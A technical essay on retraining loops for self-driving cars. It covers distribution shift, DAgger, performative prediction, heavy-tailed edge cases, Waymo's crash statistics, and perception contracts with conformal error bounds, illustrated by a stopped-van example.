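The world changes regardless of what the company does. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that ordinary things become edge cases when they appear outside the conditions of the training data, such as heavy parkas in summer or ice cream trucks in winter. Weather also creates edge cases, on a larger scale. Waymo's recall over flooded roads followed severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Retraining can keep up with such changes if they are slow compared with a round of the loop, or if they recur regularly, as winter does.

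Waymo's service also expands. In the summer of 2026, the company opened it to everyone in Dallas and Houston, prepared to drive without a human specialist in four more cities, and began testing its software on a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. A new vehicle probably changes the data even on familiar streets, because its cameras are in different places.

Waymo's mileage figures show how quickly the mix can change. The table compares the miles Waymo had driven without a human driver up to March 2026 with those it added from April to June. The last column gives the rate of crashes with a reported injury over the whole period, taken from the latest edition of Waymo's safety data hub.

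| Area | Share of miles up to March | Share of miles, April to June | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 37% | 23% | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 30% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 23% | 30% | 0.86 |
| Austin | 7% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 2% | 6% | 0.81 |

If every city's rate stayed the same, the shift away from Phoenix would raise the overall rate by about 4%, from 0.67 to 0.70, with no change to the software. An engineer who saw only the total might conclude that the latest release had made the cars slightly worse.

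The remaining cause is closed-loop shift, in which an update changes how the cars drive and therefore what they encounter. Collecting data faster doesn't remove this shift, because every update can cause it again.

A staged rollout to randomly chosen cars can help separate the effects of the update, changes in the world, and expansion to new streets. If the updated cars encounter different things from the others on the same streets, the difference is due to the update. If what the cars still running the old version encounter changes over time on streets the fleet already served, the cause is a change in the world. Whatever happens on new streets is due to expansion. This method works less well for measuring the reactions of other drivers, who may not adjust to a new driving style until most of the fleet has it.

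### The case for convergence

The best theoretical argument that such a loop can work comes from imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert such as a skilled driver. In plain imitation, the model learns only from recordings of the expert, so one mistake may put it in a situation that the expert never got into, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the model chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations in the expert's recordings. The chance of a first mistake during the drive is at most about T × ε. In the worst case, every decision after it is wrong too, which adds up to T mistakes. So

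> extra mistakes with plain imitation ≤ T² × ε

If the model has instead learned to keep its error rate at ε in the situations it gets into itself, the limit is much lower:

> extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when mistakes are easy to recover from. At five decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 300 decisions. If ε is one in 10,000 and u is 1, the upper limit for plain imitation is nine mistakes a minute, and the other limit is 0.03.

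Ross and colleagues train such a model with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and the model learns from those recordings. Then the model drives, and the expert labels each situation the model encounters with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the model on all of them, and let it drive again. After the last round, they keep the version that does best in validation.

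This looks a lot like a data engine, including the use of old recordings to limit forgetting.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track, where the kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off. A model trained only on the human's laps didn't improve with more data, because most of those laps were alike and none showed how to recover. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, a model trained by plain imitation often got the character stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped from further away. DAgger mostly fixed this, though its best version still covered only about 3,030 of the roughly 4,200 units in an average stage.

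### Conditions that a fleet doesn't meet

DAgger requires an expert label for every situation the model encounters, but a fleet that records only when a trigger fires will label only those moments. Errors that fire no trigger are therefore never collected, and the next model is not trained to correct them. Random sampling would bring the fleet closer to meeting DAgger's requirement.

The method also needs complete runs by the current model. In a car with a supervising driver, a takeover ends the run just as the model reaches the kind of difficult situation it should learn from. A driverless taxi produces longer runs but has no driver to demonstrate what the car should have done.

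These two problems are worse for planning than for perception. In perception, the correct label for a stopped van is its position, which offline software or a person can work out no matter who was driving. In planning, the correct action depends on where the car was and how fast it was going, so an expert has to judge each situation. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, because the expert would have to choose actions quickly without being able to see their effects (*Feedback in Imitation Learning*, 2021).

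Some of the mathematical conditions also don't hold. Ross and colleagues assume either a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, or a training method with an equivalent guarantee. A deep network's loss isn't strongly convex. They also assume that a given model encounters the same distribution of situations whenever it drives, which fails when the service moves to another city. And u is small only if the expert could recover from the model's mistakes, which is impossible for an expert who takes over at 20 m/s with a van 10 m ahead.

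The number of rounds the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of decisions in a drive. Ignoring constants, a one-minute drive at five decisions a second would need some 300 rounds, or 25 years of monthly releases. The racing game needed only 15, so the proof probably greatly overestimates the number needed. A more practical difficulty is that the proof guarantees only that at least one version in the series is good. That may not be the latest version, so a company that always ships its newest network isn't following the method.

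The loop can still work when these conditions aren't met. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases by how far the model strays from the expert. If the model is flexible enough to copy the expert exactly, more recordings solve the problem. If it isn't, but the expert at least occasionally gets into every situation that the model does, a simulator and the existing recordings are enough. A live expert is unavoidable only when the model reaches situations that the expert never does. They suspect that the second case is common in real applications. A very large fleet of human-driven cars makes this more plausible for driving, because some driver will eventually brake late, drift out of lane or skid, and recover.

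### A loop that doesn't settle

A small model shows how retraining could fail to converge even with perfect labels. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real car. Let e be perception's last measured position error for stopped vehicles, in metres. The planner drives more slowly when this error is large, and retraining then fits the network to the images the car records at the new speed, which are harder at higher speeds:

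> speed: v = 20 − a × e
>
> error after retraining at that speed: e = 0.01 × v

The number *a* sets how strongly the planner reacts to the error. The table shows two planners over five rounds, one starting from an error of zero and the other from 0.10 m.

| Round | Speed, a = 50 | Error, a = 50 | Speed, a = 120 | Error, a = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | – | 0.100 m |
| 1 | 20.0 m/s | 0.200 m | 8.0 m/s | 0.080 m |
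| 2 | 10.0 m/s | 0.100 m | 10.4 m/s | 0.104 m |
| 3 | 15.0 m/s | 0.150 m | 7.5 m/s | 0.075 m |
| 4 | 12.5 m/s | 0.125 m | 11.0 m/s | 0.110 m |
| 5 | 13.8 m/s | 0.138 m | 6.8 m/s | 0.068 m |

With a = 50, the error settles near 0.133 m. With a = 120, it swings wider each time. Combining the two formulas explains the difference:

> next error = 0.2 − 0.01 × a × last error

Each round multiplies the distance from the balance point by −0.01 × a. For the milder planner this factor is −0.5, so the distance halves every round. For the other planner it is −1.2, so the distance grows by a fifth every round. After 12 rounds, the formula gives a speed below zero. If the car stops instead, it alternates indefinitely from round to round between standing still and driving at 20 m/s. This happens even though each retrained network fits its latest data perfectly, because that data no longer describes the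 next version's driving.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. They proved that retraining settles if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data responds weakly enough to the model. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining may not settle. A later survey with the same title, by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares the point where retraining settles to an echo chamber, because the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, while a different model might have done better on different data.

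Keeping older data can help retraining converge. If the planner with a = 120 uses the average of the last two errors, the sequence becomes 0.100, 0.080, 0.092, 0.097, 0.087, 0.090, and settles at 0.091 m. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves a related result for retraining on the last two rounds of data together. In its setting, the data can respond about a third more strongly to the model than with only the latest round, and convergence is still guaranteed. The guarantee narrows again when the training data covers more than five rounds, but this is a limit of the proof and doesn't show that real training gets worse.

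Keeping old data is a drawback when driving conditions have changed. If the fleet enters a snowy city after 20 rounds in the desert and each round counts equally, snow makes up less than 5% of the next training set. Engineers can give the snow data more weight, but then they again rely mostly on the latest data.

The steeper planner in the example is unrealistic, because it would slow down by 12 m/s for every extra 10 cm of error. But a sudden threshold can produce a similarly steep response, for example if a company allows its cars onto faster roads when a score passes some limit and takes them off again when the score falls. It is unknown whether any real fleet behaves like this. The instability in *World Engine*'s later rounds probably came from the small planner's limited capacity instead.

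The example also shows that whether a loop converges does not determine whether it meets a contract. The milder planner's loop settles at an error of 0.133 m, so it would permanently fail a contract with a 0.10 m limit. The other loop never settles, but its error never exceeds 0.20 m, so it meets the van contract's 0.5 m limit in every round.

### How much harm a shift can do

A company can put a limit on the damage from a shift without knowing whether its loop converges. Let f(s) be the chance that perception fails in situation s, so that the overall failure rate is the sum of p(s) × f(s). If no situation becomes more than w times as frequent after the update, then every term in the sum grows at most w-fold, and so does the total:

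> new failure rate ≤ w × old failure rate

If w is 20, a network that fails in 0.1% of encounters would fail in at most 2%. Spencer and colleagues prove a version of this bound for a sequence of decisions.

The failure rate comes close to the limit when failures are concentrated in the situations that become more common. In the shadow-mode example, late braking went from 2% of encounters to 90%, so w was 45. The failure rate before release was just under 0.1%, which put the limit at about 4.5%, and the rate after release was 3.6%. If the failures had been in early-braking encounters instead, the same shift would have lowered the failure rate.

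By the same formula, to be sure of a failure rate of at most 0.1% after a shift with w = 20, engineers need a rate of at most 0.005% before it. Supporting that with 95% confidence takes 60,000 encounters without a failure, 20 times the 3,000 needed to support 0.1%. The factors also multiply over successive releases. If each of five updates doubles the frequency of the same situation, it becomes 32 times as common as in the original test, and a failure rate of 0.1% could become 3.2%. Using a fresh random sample for each release limits w to the effect of a single update.

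Estimating w is harder. A company can sort its logs by speed, distance and light, and compare each category's share before and after a small first rollout. But two encounters in the same category can still differ in ways nobody recorded. If a situation never occurred in the old data, its frequency has grown by an infinite factor, and the formula gives no protection.

A contract that holds in every condition avoids this problem, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how common each condition is. Engineers don't have to predict whether the next planner will brake later or whether the fleet will drive more at dusk. This is the main practical advantage of the stricter reading of the contract, and it can justify the much larger test.

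The guarantee holds only if the conditions are narrow enough. Suppose engineers test "clear midday" as one condition, and the network does worse at midday when the car approaches fast. The test result averages over slow and fast approaches, so an update that makes fast approaches more common raises the failure rate within that condition. The definition of the condition would have to include approach speed. The guarantee also covers only shifts among the allowed conditions, so it doesn't help when the service moves to a snowy city.

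### Situations nobody has seen

Every test so far requires engineers to name the situations or at least collect examples of them. Koopman has argued for years that driving contains too many rare situations for this. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles on average. A company tests both for a billion miles and fixes everything it finds.

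| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds found in a billion miles | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of rare event, each one appears about ten times during testing and the car becomes very safe, but if there are 100,000, the same effort produces almost no improvement. The second distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of event is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that together they account for much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe.

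A large enough fleet changes these figures a good deal. Tesla's nine billion miles of supervised driving would have exposed about 9% of the 100,000 kinds. Finding half of them would take about 69 billion miles. That is far beyond any robotaxi fleet today, but all the vehicles in the United States together drive that far in about eight days. Although it would still need triggers that detect the surprises, a fleet of many millions of customers' cars could work through even a long tail, as the data engine's supporters can fairly argue.

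Koopman's example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Retraining on a mattress in the road may well help with sofas. If every fix covered ten similar kinds, a billion miles of testing would remove about 10% of the danger rather than 1%. However, Koopman observes that some edge cases are new combinations of familiar things, and fixes for these may generalise less easily. For example, a car should stop and then go if somebody is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, it should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. Koopman also doubts that retraining on a case always fixes that case, and cites the school-bus violations.

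Nobody has shown how heavy the tail of driving hazards is, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase "heavy tail" in his talk. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that extreme behaviour by both human drivers and automated cars follows a power law, in which rare values become less likely only slowly. This fits Koopman's argument, but the finding concerns the randomness of driving behaviour and doesn't count the different kinds of hazard on the road.

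### Estimating the unseen share

A company can estimate from its own logs how much it hasn't seen yet. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and it uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

> chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

If the log holds 10,000 unusual events, and 300 kinds appear in it only once, about 3% of future unusual events should be of a kind that isn't in the log. A kind seen only once was nearly missed, so the number of such kinds indicates how many others the log is missing.

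The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two cars, each of which meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The car with 100 kinds of surprise meets nearly every kind several times, so its estimate is close to zero. For the other car, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind it meets only once, so its estimate is 99%.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of events. With 10,000 events, the typical error is up to 0.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell 3% from 99%, but not to establish that the unseen share is below 0.1%.

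Two recent papers adapt the idea to machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts situations seen fewer than a chosen number of times, as well as those never seen. This suits a data engine better, since two examples of vans in low sun are unlikely to prepare a network for them. The ordinary method becomes unreliable if a team keeps testing until the estimate looks good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a version that remains valid whenever the team stops.

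Both the original method and its usual guarantees assume that all events are independent draws from one distribution. An update can break this assumption. Suppose the estimated share of events that are of new kinds is 3%, and the next release allows the cars onto freeways, where a fifth of all events then occur. If half of the freeway events are of new kinds, the true share is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50%, or 12.4%, and nothing in the old log would indicate the increase.

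Fixing errors can distort the count in the opposite direction. If engineers fix each kind of failure as soon as it appears and it doesn't recur, nearly every kind in the failure log will have occurred exactly once. The estimate then stays high even if hardly any new kinds are left. To avoid this, the company has to count situations whether or not the car handled them well, for example every mattress on the road and not just those the car hit. The estimated unseen share also goes up if engineers divide events more finely, for example by treating mattresses of different colours as separate kinds.

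### Waymo's crash record

These worries are theoretical, and there is a large and growing record of actual driving to set against them. The latest edition of Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It compares the cars' crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The earliest figure in the table below comes from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the others from successive editions of the hub (Waymo; Waymo, 2026).

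| Miles driven | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployment | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 56 million | 85% | – | – |
| About 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| About 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

This is strong evidence that the whole system causes far less harm than average human driving. The comparison is imperfect, and Waymo acknowledges that human crash records are incomplete, but such errors would have to be enormous to explain an 82% gap. Each edition includes all the earlier miles, but more than a third of the miles in the latest one are new since the 170-million-mile edition. For the overall gap to stay at 82%, performance in those new miles must have been about as good as before, even though the service was moving into harder areas.

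Waymo's crash data is weaker evidence that the cars are still improving. The reduction in injury crashes has been flat for three editions. The improvement in serious crashes, from 92% to 95%, rests on very few events. The percentages imply that Waymo had counted three such crashes by the 170-million-mile edition and no more in the next 100 million miles. If the rate hadn't changed, there would have been about a one-in-six chance of no more crashes over that distance. The count may also rise, because Waymo lists a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

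The total crash rate can also improve while perception stops meeting its contract. Suppose that perception's miss rate for stopped vehicles rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, while a more cautious planner reduces the share of misses that end in a crash from 10% to 3%. Crashes fall from 100 to 60 per million encounters, but perception now breaks its contract, and more of its misses might end in crashes under the next planner.

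Waymo's results vary widely by type of crash, which the total doesn't show. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human level, while rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below. The rear-end figure includes crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car, and the hub doesn't assign fault, so the figure doesn't measure how well the cars detect stopped vehicles. The comparison excludes freeways and violations that hurt nobody, so the school-bus failures don't affect the hub's figures.

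Those failures also show the risk of judging a new software version by an earlier version's safety record. Koopman argued that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the millions of safe miles before it were driven by different software and didn't predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

Results for each software release would show whether repeated retraining converges, but Waymo doesn't publish them. Waymo says most of its safety research pools all driverless miles to date because dividing them would reduce statistical power. This is a fair reason for crashes. In spring 2026, the fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the five areas in the hub. A release that ran on the whole fleet for four weeks would have had 10 or 11 crashes with a reported injury, and two equally safe releases would differ by five or more such crashes about a third of the time. Serious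 crashes are so rare that most releases would have none.

The same objection doesn't apply to more frequent events, such as hard braking or the thousands of school buses the cars encounter each week. Waymo says more mileage will allow studies of shorter periods. Outside researchers can already compare one quarter with another, because the hub's downloads give the day and location of each crash. To compare releases, they would also need to know which software version each car was running, and that isn't among the data Waymo describes.

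## Building explicit contracts into the loop

A data engine of the usual kind collects failures, but the collection doesn't show which ones broke a guarantee that planning relies on and which ones happened in conditions the guarantee never covered. A company could find out by testing the contract itself in every round:

1. Write the assumption and the guarantee in terms that software can check.
2. Save a clip whenever either of them fails.
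3. Sort each clip by whether the assumption or the guarantee broke.
4. Choose a repair: retrain the network, give the planner a wider margin, or restrict where and when the cars drive.
5. Check the contract again for the new release.

Researchers have demonstrated most parts of this procedure separately, usually in simulation or on small vehicles, but no carmaker has publicly described running them together.

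### One round with the stopped van

The van contract assumes a dry road and a speed of at most 20 m/s, and it guarantees that the network will report the van by the time it is 80 m away. The car can measure its speed and estimate from its cameras and wipers whether the road is wet. It can't tell at 80 m that the network has missed the van, because it doesn't know about a van it hasn't detected. But if the network first reports the van at 45 m, the car can then work out that the report came 35 m late.

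A trigger on late reports doesn't depend on hard braking, so it also works when the driver stops gently. It even works for a van on the shoulder, if the network detects the van as the car gets closer. It can't catch vans that the network never detects, and finding those still requires random sampling and offline labels.

Suppose a million cars each meet one stopped vehicle in a month, and the trigger saves 2,500 late reports. The engineers sort them like this:

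| What happened | Late reports | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A bend, crest or other vehicle hid the van until it was closer than 80 m | 1,100 | Add a clear line of sight to the assumption, and slow down where the view is short |
| The road was wet or the car was going faster than 20 m/s | 760 | Enforce the limits, or write another contract for these conditions |
| The assumption held, with low sun ahead | 400 | Slow down in low sun now, and retrain |
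| The assumption held, in other conditions | 240 | Add the clips to the training set |

As written, the contract requires the perception system to report vans hidden behind a bend, which no perception system can do. Limiting the assumption to vans in clear line of sight corrects the wording, but planning then has to deal with the hidden vans that the contract no longer covers.

If 800,000 encounters satisfy the corrected assumption, the 640 remaining failures are 0.08% of them, so the contract holds on average. But it fails badly in low sun, where 400 of 800 reports were late.

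Retraining takes time, so the planner needs a wider margin in the meantime. Suppose the network reported every van in low sun by the time it was 45 m away. With a one-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) stops in about 37 m. That leaves 7 m after allowing for the 0.5 m position error. The car can decide when to slow down without a neural network, by calculating the sun's direction from the date, time and position and comparing it with its heading. On a cloudy evening it would slow down unnecessarily, but this would only lengthen the trip.

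The 45 m figure is a new guarantee, and 800 encounters without a later report support it only at about 99.6%. If random samples showed that the network was missing some of these vans completely, a lower speed wouldn't be enough, and the company would have to keep its cars off roads that face the low sun.

The temporary speed limit also affects the test of the retrained network. Self-driving cars now approach vans in low sun at 16 m/s, so their recordings can't show how the new network performs at 20 m/s. That evidence has to come from test cars, or from human-driven cars running the new network in shadow mode. At 800 low-sun encounters a month, collecting 3,000 would take almost four months even if all of them counted. The company should keep the lower speed until it has collected them, however well the new network does on the stored clips.

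### Deriving the guarantee from the car's safety

The limits of 80 m and 0.5 m came from a simple stopping calculation. Researchers led by Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois derive such limits more systematically. The Nautilus article *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares their idea to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver whose speedometer reads up to 5 km/h too low can still obey the speed limit by keeping the reading at least 5 km/h below it.

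Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, begin with a controller that they can prove safe if perception is perfect. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that remains true after every step if it was true before, such as the car being within its lane. They then look for errors that the controller can tolerate. In the notation used earlier, with g for the controller and f for the physics, the test is

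> reporting y when the true state is x is acceptable if f(x, g(y)) still satisfies the invariant

The acceptable error depends on the situation. A car centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. To find a compact rule for which errors are acceptable, a learning program builds a decision tree that allows the errors the network made on a set of images. A verification program then searches for an error that the tree allows but the controller can't tolerate, and the learning program uses any such error to revise the tree. Astorga and colleagues applied this method to an electric vehicle that follows lanes and a farm robot that drives between crop rows.

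Astorga and colleagues point out that checking perception against such a contract is stricter than checking whether the vehicle stayed safe. An error that did no harm on a dry road can still break the contract, because it would have been dangerous at another speed or on a wet road. The approach is therefore well suited to the van on the shoulder. However, it requires the true positions, so they propose it for places with special sensors.

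A mathematical proof can show that the vehicle is safe if perception meets the contract, but only testing can show that perception meets it, because nobody can specify every image that a scene might produce. The contract also has to be neither too detailed nor too loose. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes the two extremes. A contract that allows only the network's exact outputs is as hard to analyse as the network itself, while one that allows every output can't support any proof of safety.

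### Shrinking the conditions until the proof works

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) automate one kind of repair, restricting the conditions in which the vehicle operates. Their program learns how large the perception errors are over a range of conditions and checks whether the vehicle stays within safe limits. If it doesn't, the program removes some conditions and repeats the process.

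One test used a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, descending from 2.3 km away. The conditions were the brightness of the ambient light and the sun's angle. After 12 rounds, the program had found a set of conditions under which the proof worked. All 30 simulated landings within that set were safe, while eight of ten outside it broke the safety requirement. The program also found that glare could make the runway too bright for the network even when the ambient light was close to normal. In a drone-racing simulation, all 20 flights inside the accepted conditions succeeded and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

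The contract didn't cover all of perception's errors, though. It only had to cover 90% of perception's outputs for the aircraft and 70% for the drone. During the 30 safe landings, about 1.4% of outputs fell outside the contract, or roughly 14 per landing. The proof holds only if none do, so strictly it didn't apply to a typical landing. An occasional bad estimate probably does little harm to a slowly descending aircraft, but in driving, detecting a stopped van late could cause a crash.

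The method's sample-size formula also becomes expensive at higher levels. To keep the gap between measured and true coverage below ε, with a chance δ of being wrong, it requires

> n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, the formula requires about 34,500 samples. An ε of 0.05% would suit the van contract better, but it raises the requirement to 13.8 million. The clean-run rule from release testing requires only about 6,900 encounters to support 99.9% at the same confidence, but it allows no failures.

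A newer paper, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar search to real scenery. It requires a landing aircraft's error to keep shrinking until the aircraft is less than 3.6 m from its planned path. The researchers found conditions that meet this requirement in simulated scenes and in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with added changes in light and snow. The images look much more like real approaches, but the aircraft's motion was still simulated.

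### Driving for the worst state the contract allows

Perception contracts can also widen the planner's margin while the car is driving. In *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model to output a set of values that contains the true value with high probability, and used it for safe control with a quadcopter's vision system. Miao and colleagues built similar software for simulated cruise control, which infers which true states could have produced perception's output and acts on the riskiest. If perception reports a car 30 m ahead but the distance could be as little as 22 m, the controller brakes as if the car were 22 m away.

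Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road shape, weather and controller. Without the correction, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of them, including every combination with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the completion time by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, perception broke the learned contract. The researchers chose extreme weather, so the 45 failures don't measure how often the system would fail in ordinary driving.

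This contract, learned from 5,000 examples collected in three hours of simulated driving, contained the true state in 91.2% of the held-out examples. Clips of the remaining 8.8% would be useful in a data engine because they show where the planner's margin is too narrow.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues work out what the rest of a system needs from perception without examining the perception network. They apply this approach to TaxiNet, a vision network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on its line, and derive the weakest assumption about perception under which the aircraft stays safe. A safety monitor reads the network's estimates of position and heading, and a table of probabilities describes the network's errors. The table gives a 96.2% chance of a correct report when the aircraft is in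 one position category, but only 60.2% in another.

A table like this can make persistent errors look rare. If the network misplaces the aircraft 39.8% of the time and each error is independent, the chance of five wrong reports in a row is 1%. If glare causes the errors and lasts for the whole approach, that chance could be close to 39.8%.

### Monitoring the assumption

A contract protects the car only while its assumption holds, so the car has to detect when the assumption fails. Speed and the sun's direction are easy to monitor. A contract covering the school-bus failures would have needed an assumption like "the car has a clear view of the bus's signals", which is much harder to define. A tree may hide the lights but not the stop arm, and the view may be clear from one lane but not from the next.

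*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines conditions through embeddings instead of measurements such as distance and angle. For example, engineers might collect images with a clear view of a bus and have the monitor check whether the current image has a similar embedding. According to the paper, however, closeness between embeddings doesn't always match the distinction that matters. Two images of a bus could have very similar embeddings even if a branch hides the stop arm in one of them.

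A monitor's mistakes count toward the failures a contract allows. If the assumption fails in 2% of encounters and the monitor catches 90% of these, the car relies on an invalid guarantee in 0.2% of encounters. That is twice the failure rate the van contract allows, although perception may still succeed in many of those encounters. The problem is worse for contracts with several assumptions, because five monitors that are each right 99% of the time may all be right at once only 95% of the time. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) cites a method for combining the confidence of several assumption monitors.

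### Error bounds from held-out encounters

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns errors on held-out data into a bound on the next error. It works for any network and needs no theory of how the errors arise. The engineers run the network on n labelled encounters that it didn't train on and sort its position errors from smallest to largest. For a bound that covers the next encounter with probability 1 − α, they take the error at this rank, rounded up:

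> rank = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 encounters, and with exactly 999, the bound is the largest error among them. If that error is 0.62 m, the network hasn't met the contract's 0.5 m limit. The planner could use 0.62 m as its margin until a better network is ready.

The 99.9% is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. With 999 encounters, there is a 37% chance that the bound from their particular sample covers fewer than 99.9% of future encounters. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 encounters, the same number as in a release test without failures.

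The method also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix of situations as the held-out ones, which is no longer true if an update changes how the car drives. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that engineers can correct for this by weighting each held-out encounter by the ratio of its situation's new frequency to its old one. They need to know these ratios, which are as hard to estimate here as they are for the w-fold bound on failures after an update.

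Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the ratios by adjusting α after every observation:

> next α = current α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. A miss lowers α, which makes the next bound wider. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target however the data changes. Gibbs and Candès tested this on stock-market volatility and US election results, where the true answer soon becomes known, but a car may never obtain the true position of a van it passed.

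The long-run guarantee may also take a very long time to apply. With γ = 0.005 and a target of 0.1%, the formula guarantees a miss rate within 0.05 percentage points of the target only after about 400,000 encounters. A large fleet could pool its data and reach that number in weeks, but the pooled average wouldn't guarantee the miss rate of any particular car. In the van example, a target of 0.1% allows 800 misses in 800,000 encounters, so the method would meet its target exactly even if those misses were all 800 of the encounters in low sun.

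Engineers can instead calculate a separate bound for each condition. They then need at least 999 held-out encounters per condition, or about 20,000 for 20 conditions.

### Rechecking after an update

Contracts can reduce the work of approving a new release, because engineers need to test only the parts that changed. Vin and colleagues showed the potential saving on a simulated emergency brake that uses a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. They assume that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The system uses the median of the three distances, so two accurate sensors are enough even if the camera is wrong. The proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so all the testing time can go to the other 65%.

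After eight hours of simulation, this approach supported a 94.59% probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% from whole-system testing. Fifteen minutes of the combined approach gave a better result than eight hours of whole-system testing. For a simulated drone, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%. The brake example is much simpler than a real car, because its "camera" is just the true distance plus random noise. Even the car's 94.59% result allows more than 50 times the failure rate in the van contract.

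Retesting only the changed part can be unsafe when a guarantee is an average. Engineers would then have to retest perception even if they changed only the planner, as the late-braking example showed.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check whether an old proof still applies. They divide the vehicle's possible states into small regions and estimate a range for the probability of each perception error in each region. A program calculates the lowest probability of success these ranges allow. When the environment changes, the researchers collect new data and calculate the probability that the new error rates still lie within the old ranges. A company could do the same for each retrained network, though Peper and colleagues tested only changes of environment.

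In Peper and colleagues' simplest experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a point in a square divided into 576 regions. The confidence that the old model still applied was between 65% and 78% in four unchanged environments and zero in ten changed ones. But even the mildest change cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. They left out smaller changes because they couldn't determine whether the old model still applied. A retrained network that has become slightly worse would probably be one of these untested cases. The confidence score is also a median over the regions, so it can stay high when the old model no longer fits in almost half of them.

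The method also scales poorly. The other experiment, a simulated car on a hill, has only two state variables, position and speed, but it needed 1,008 regions and about 23,000 transitions between them. A road scene with ten other vehicles would have dozens of variables.

### Safety performance indicators

Companies can start monitoring their safety claims before these methods mature. UL 4600, the American safety-case standard, calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and the company has to investigate. Koopman, who helped write the standard, distinguishes these indicators from ordinary performance figures, which can improve overall while an individual safety claim is false.

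For the van contract, one indicator could be the number of late reports per 1,000 encounters, with a threshold of one. Another could track whether the assumption holds, for example by counting how often the cars exceed 20 m/s on roads where the contract should apply. Waymo's monitoring worked similarly in October 2025, when a rise in the rate of passing school buses led its engineers to the conflict between prediction and planning.

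Indicators work well for common events. In 800,000 encounters, a contract that allows a 0.1% failure rate permits 800 late reports, and chance alone would very rarely raise the count to 900. In the 800 low-sun encounters, the same rate permits 0.8 late reports. Three or more late reports would occur by chance in about 5% of months, so the company would often need several months of data to confirm a problem.

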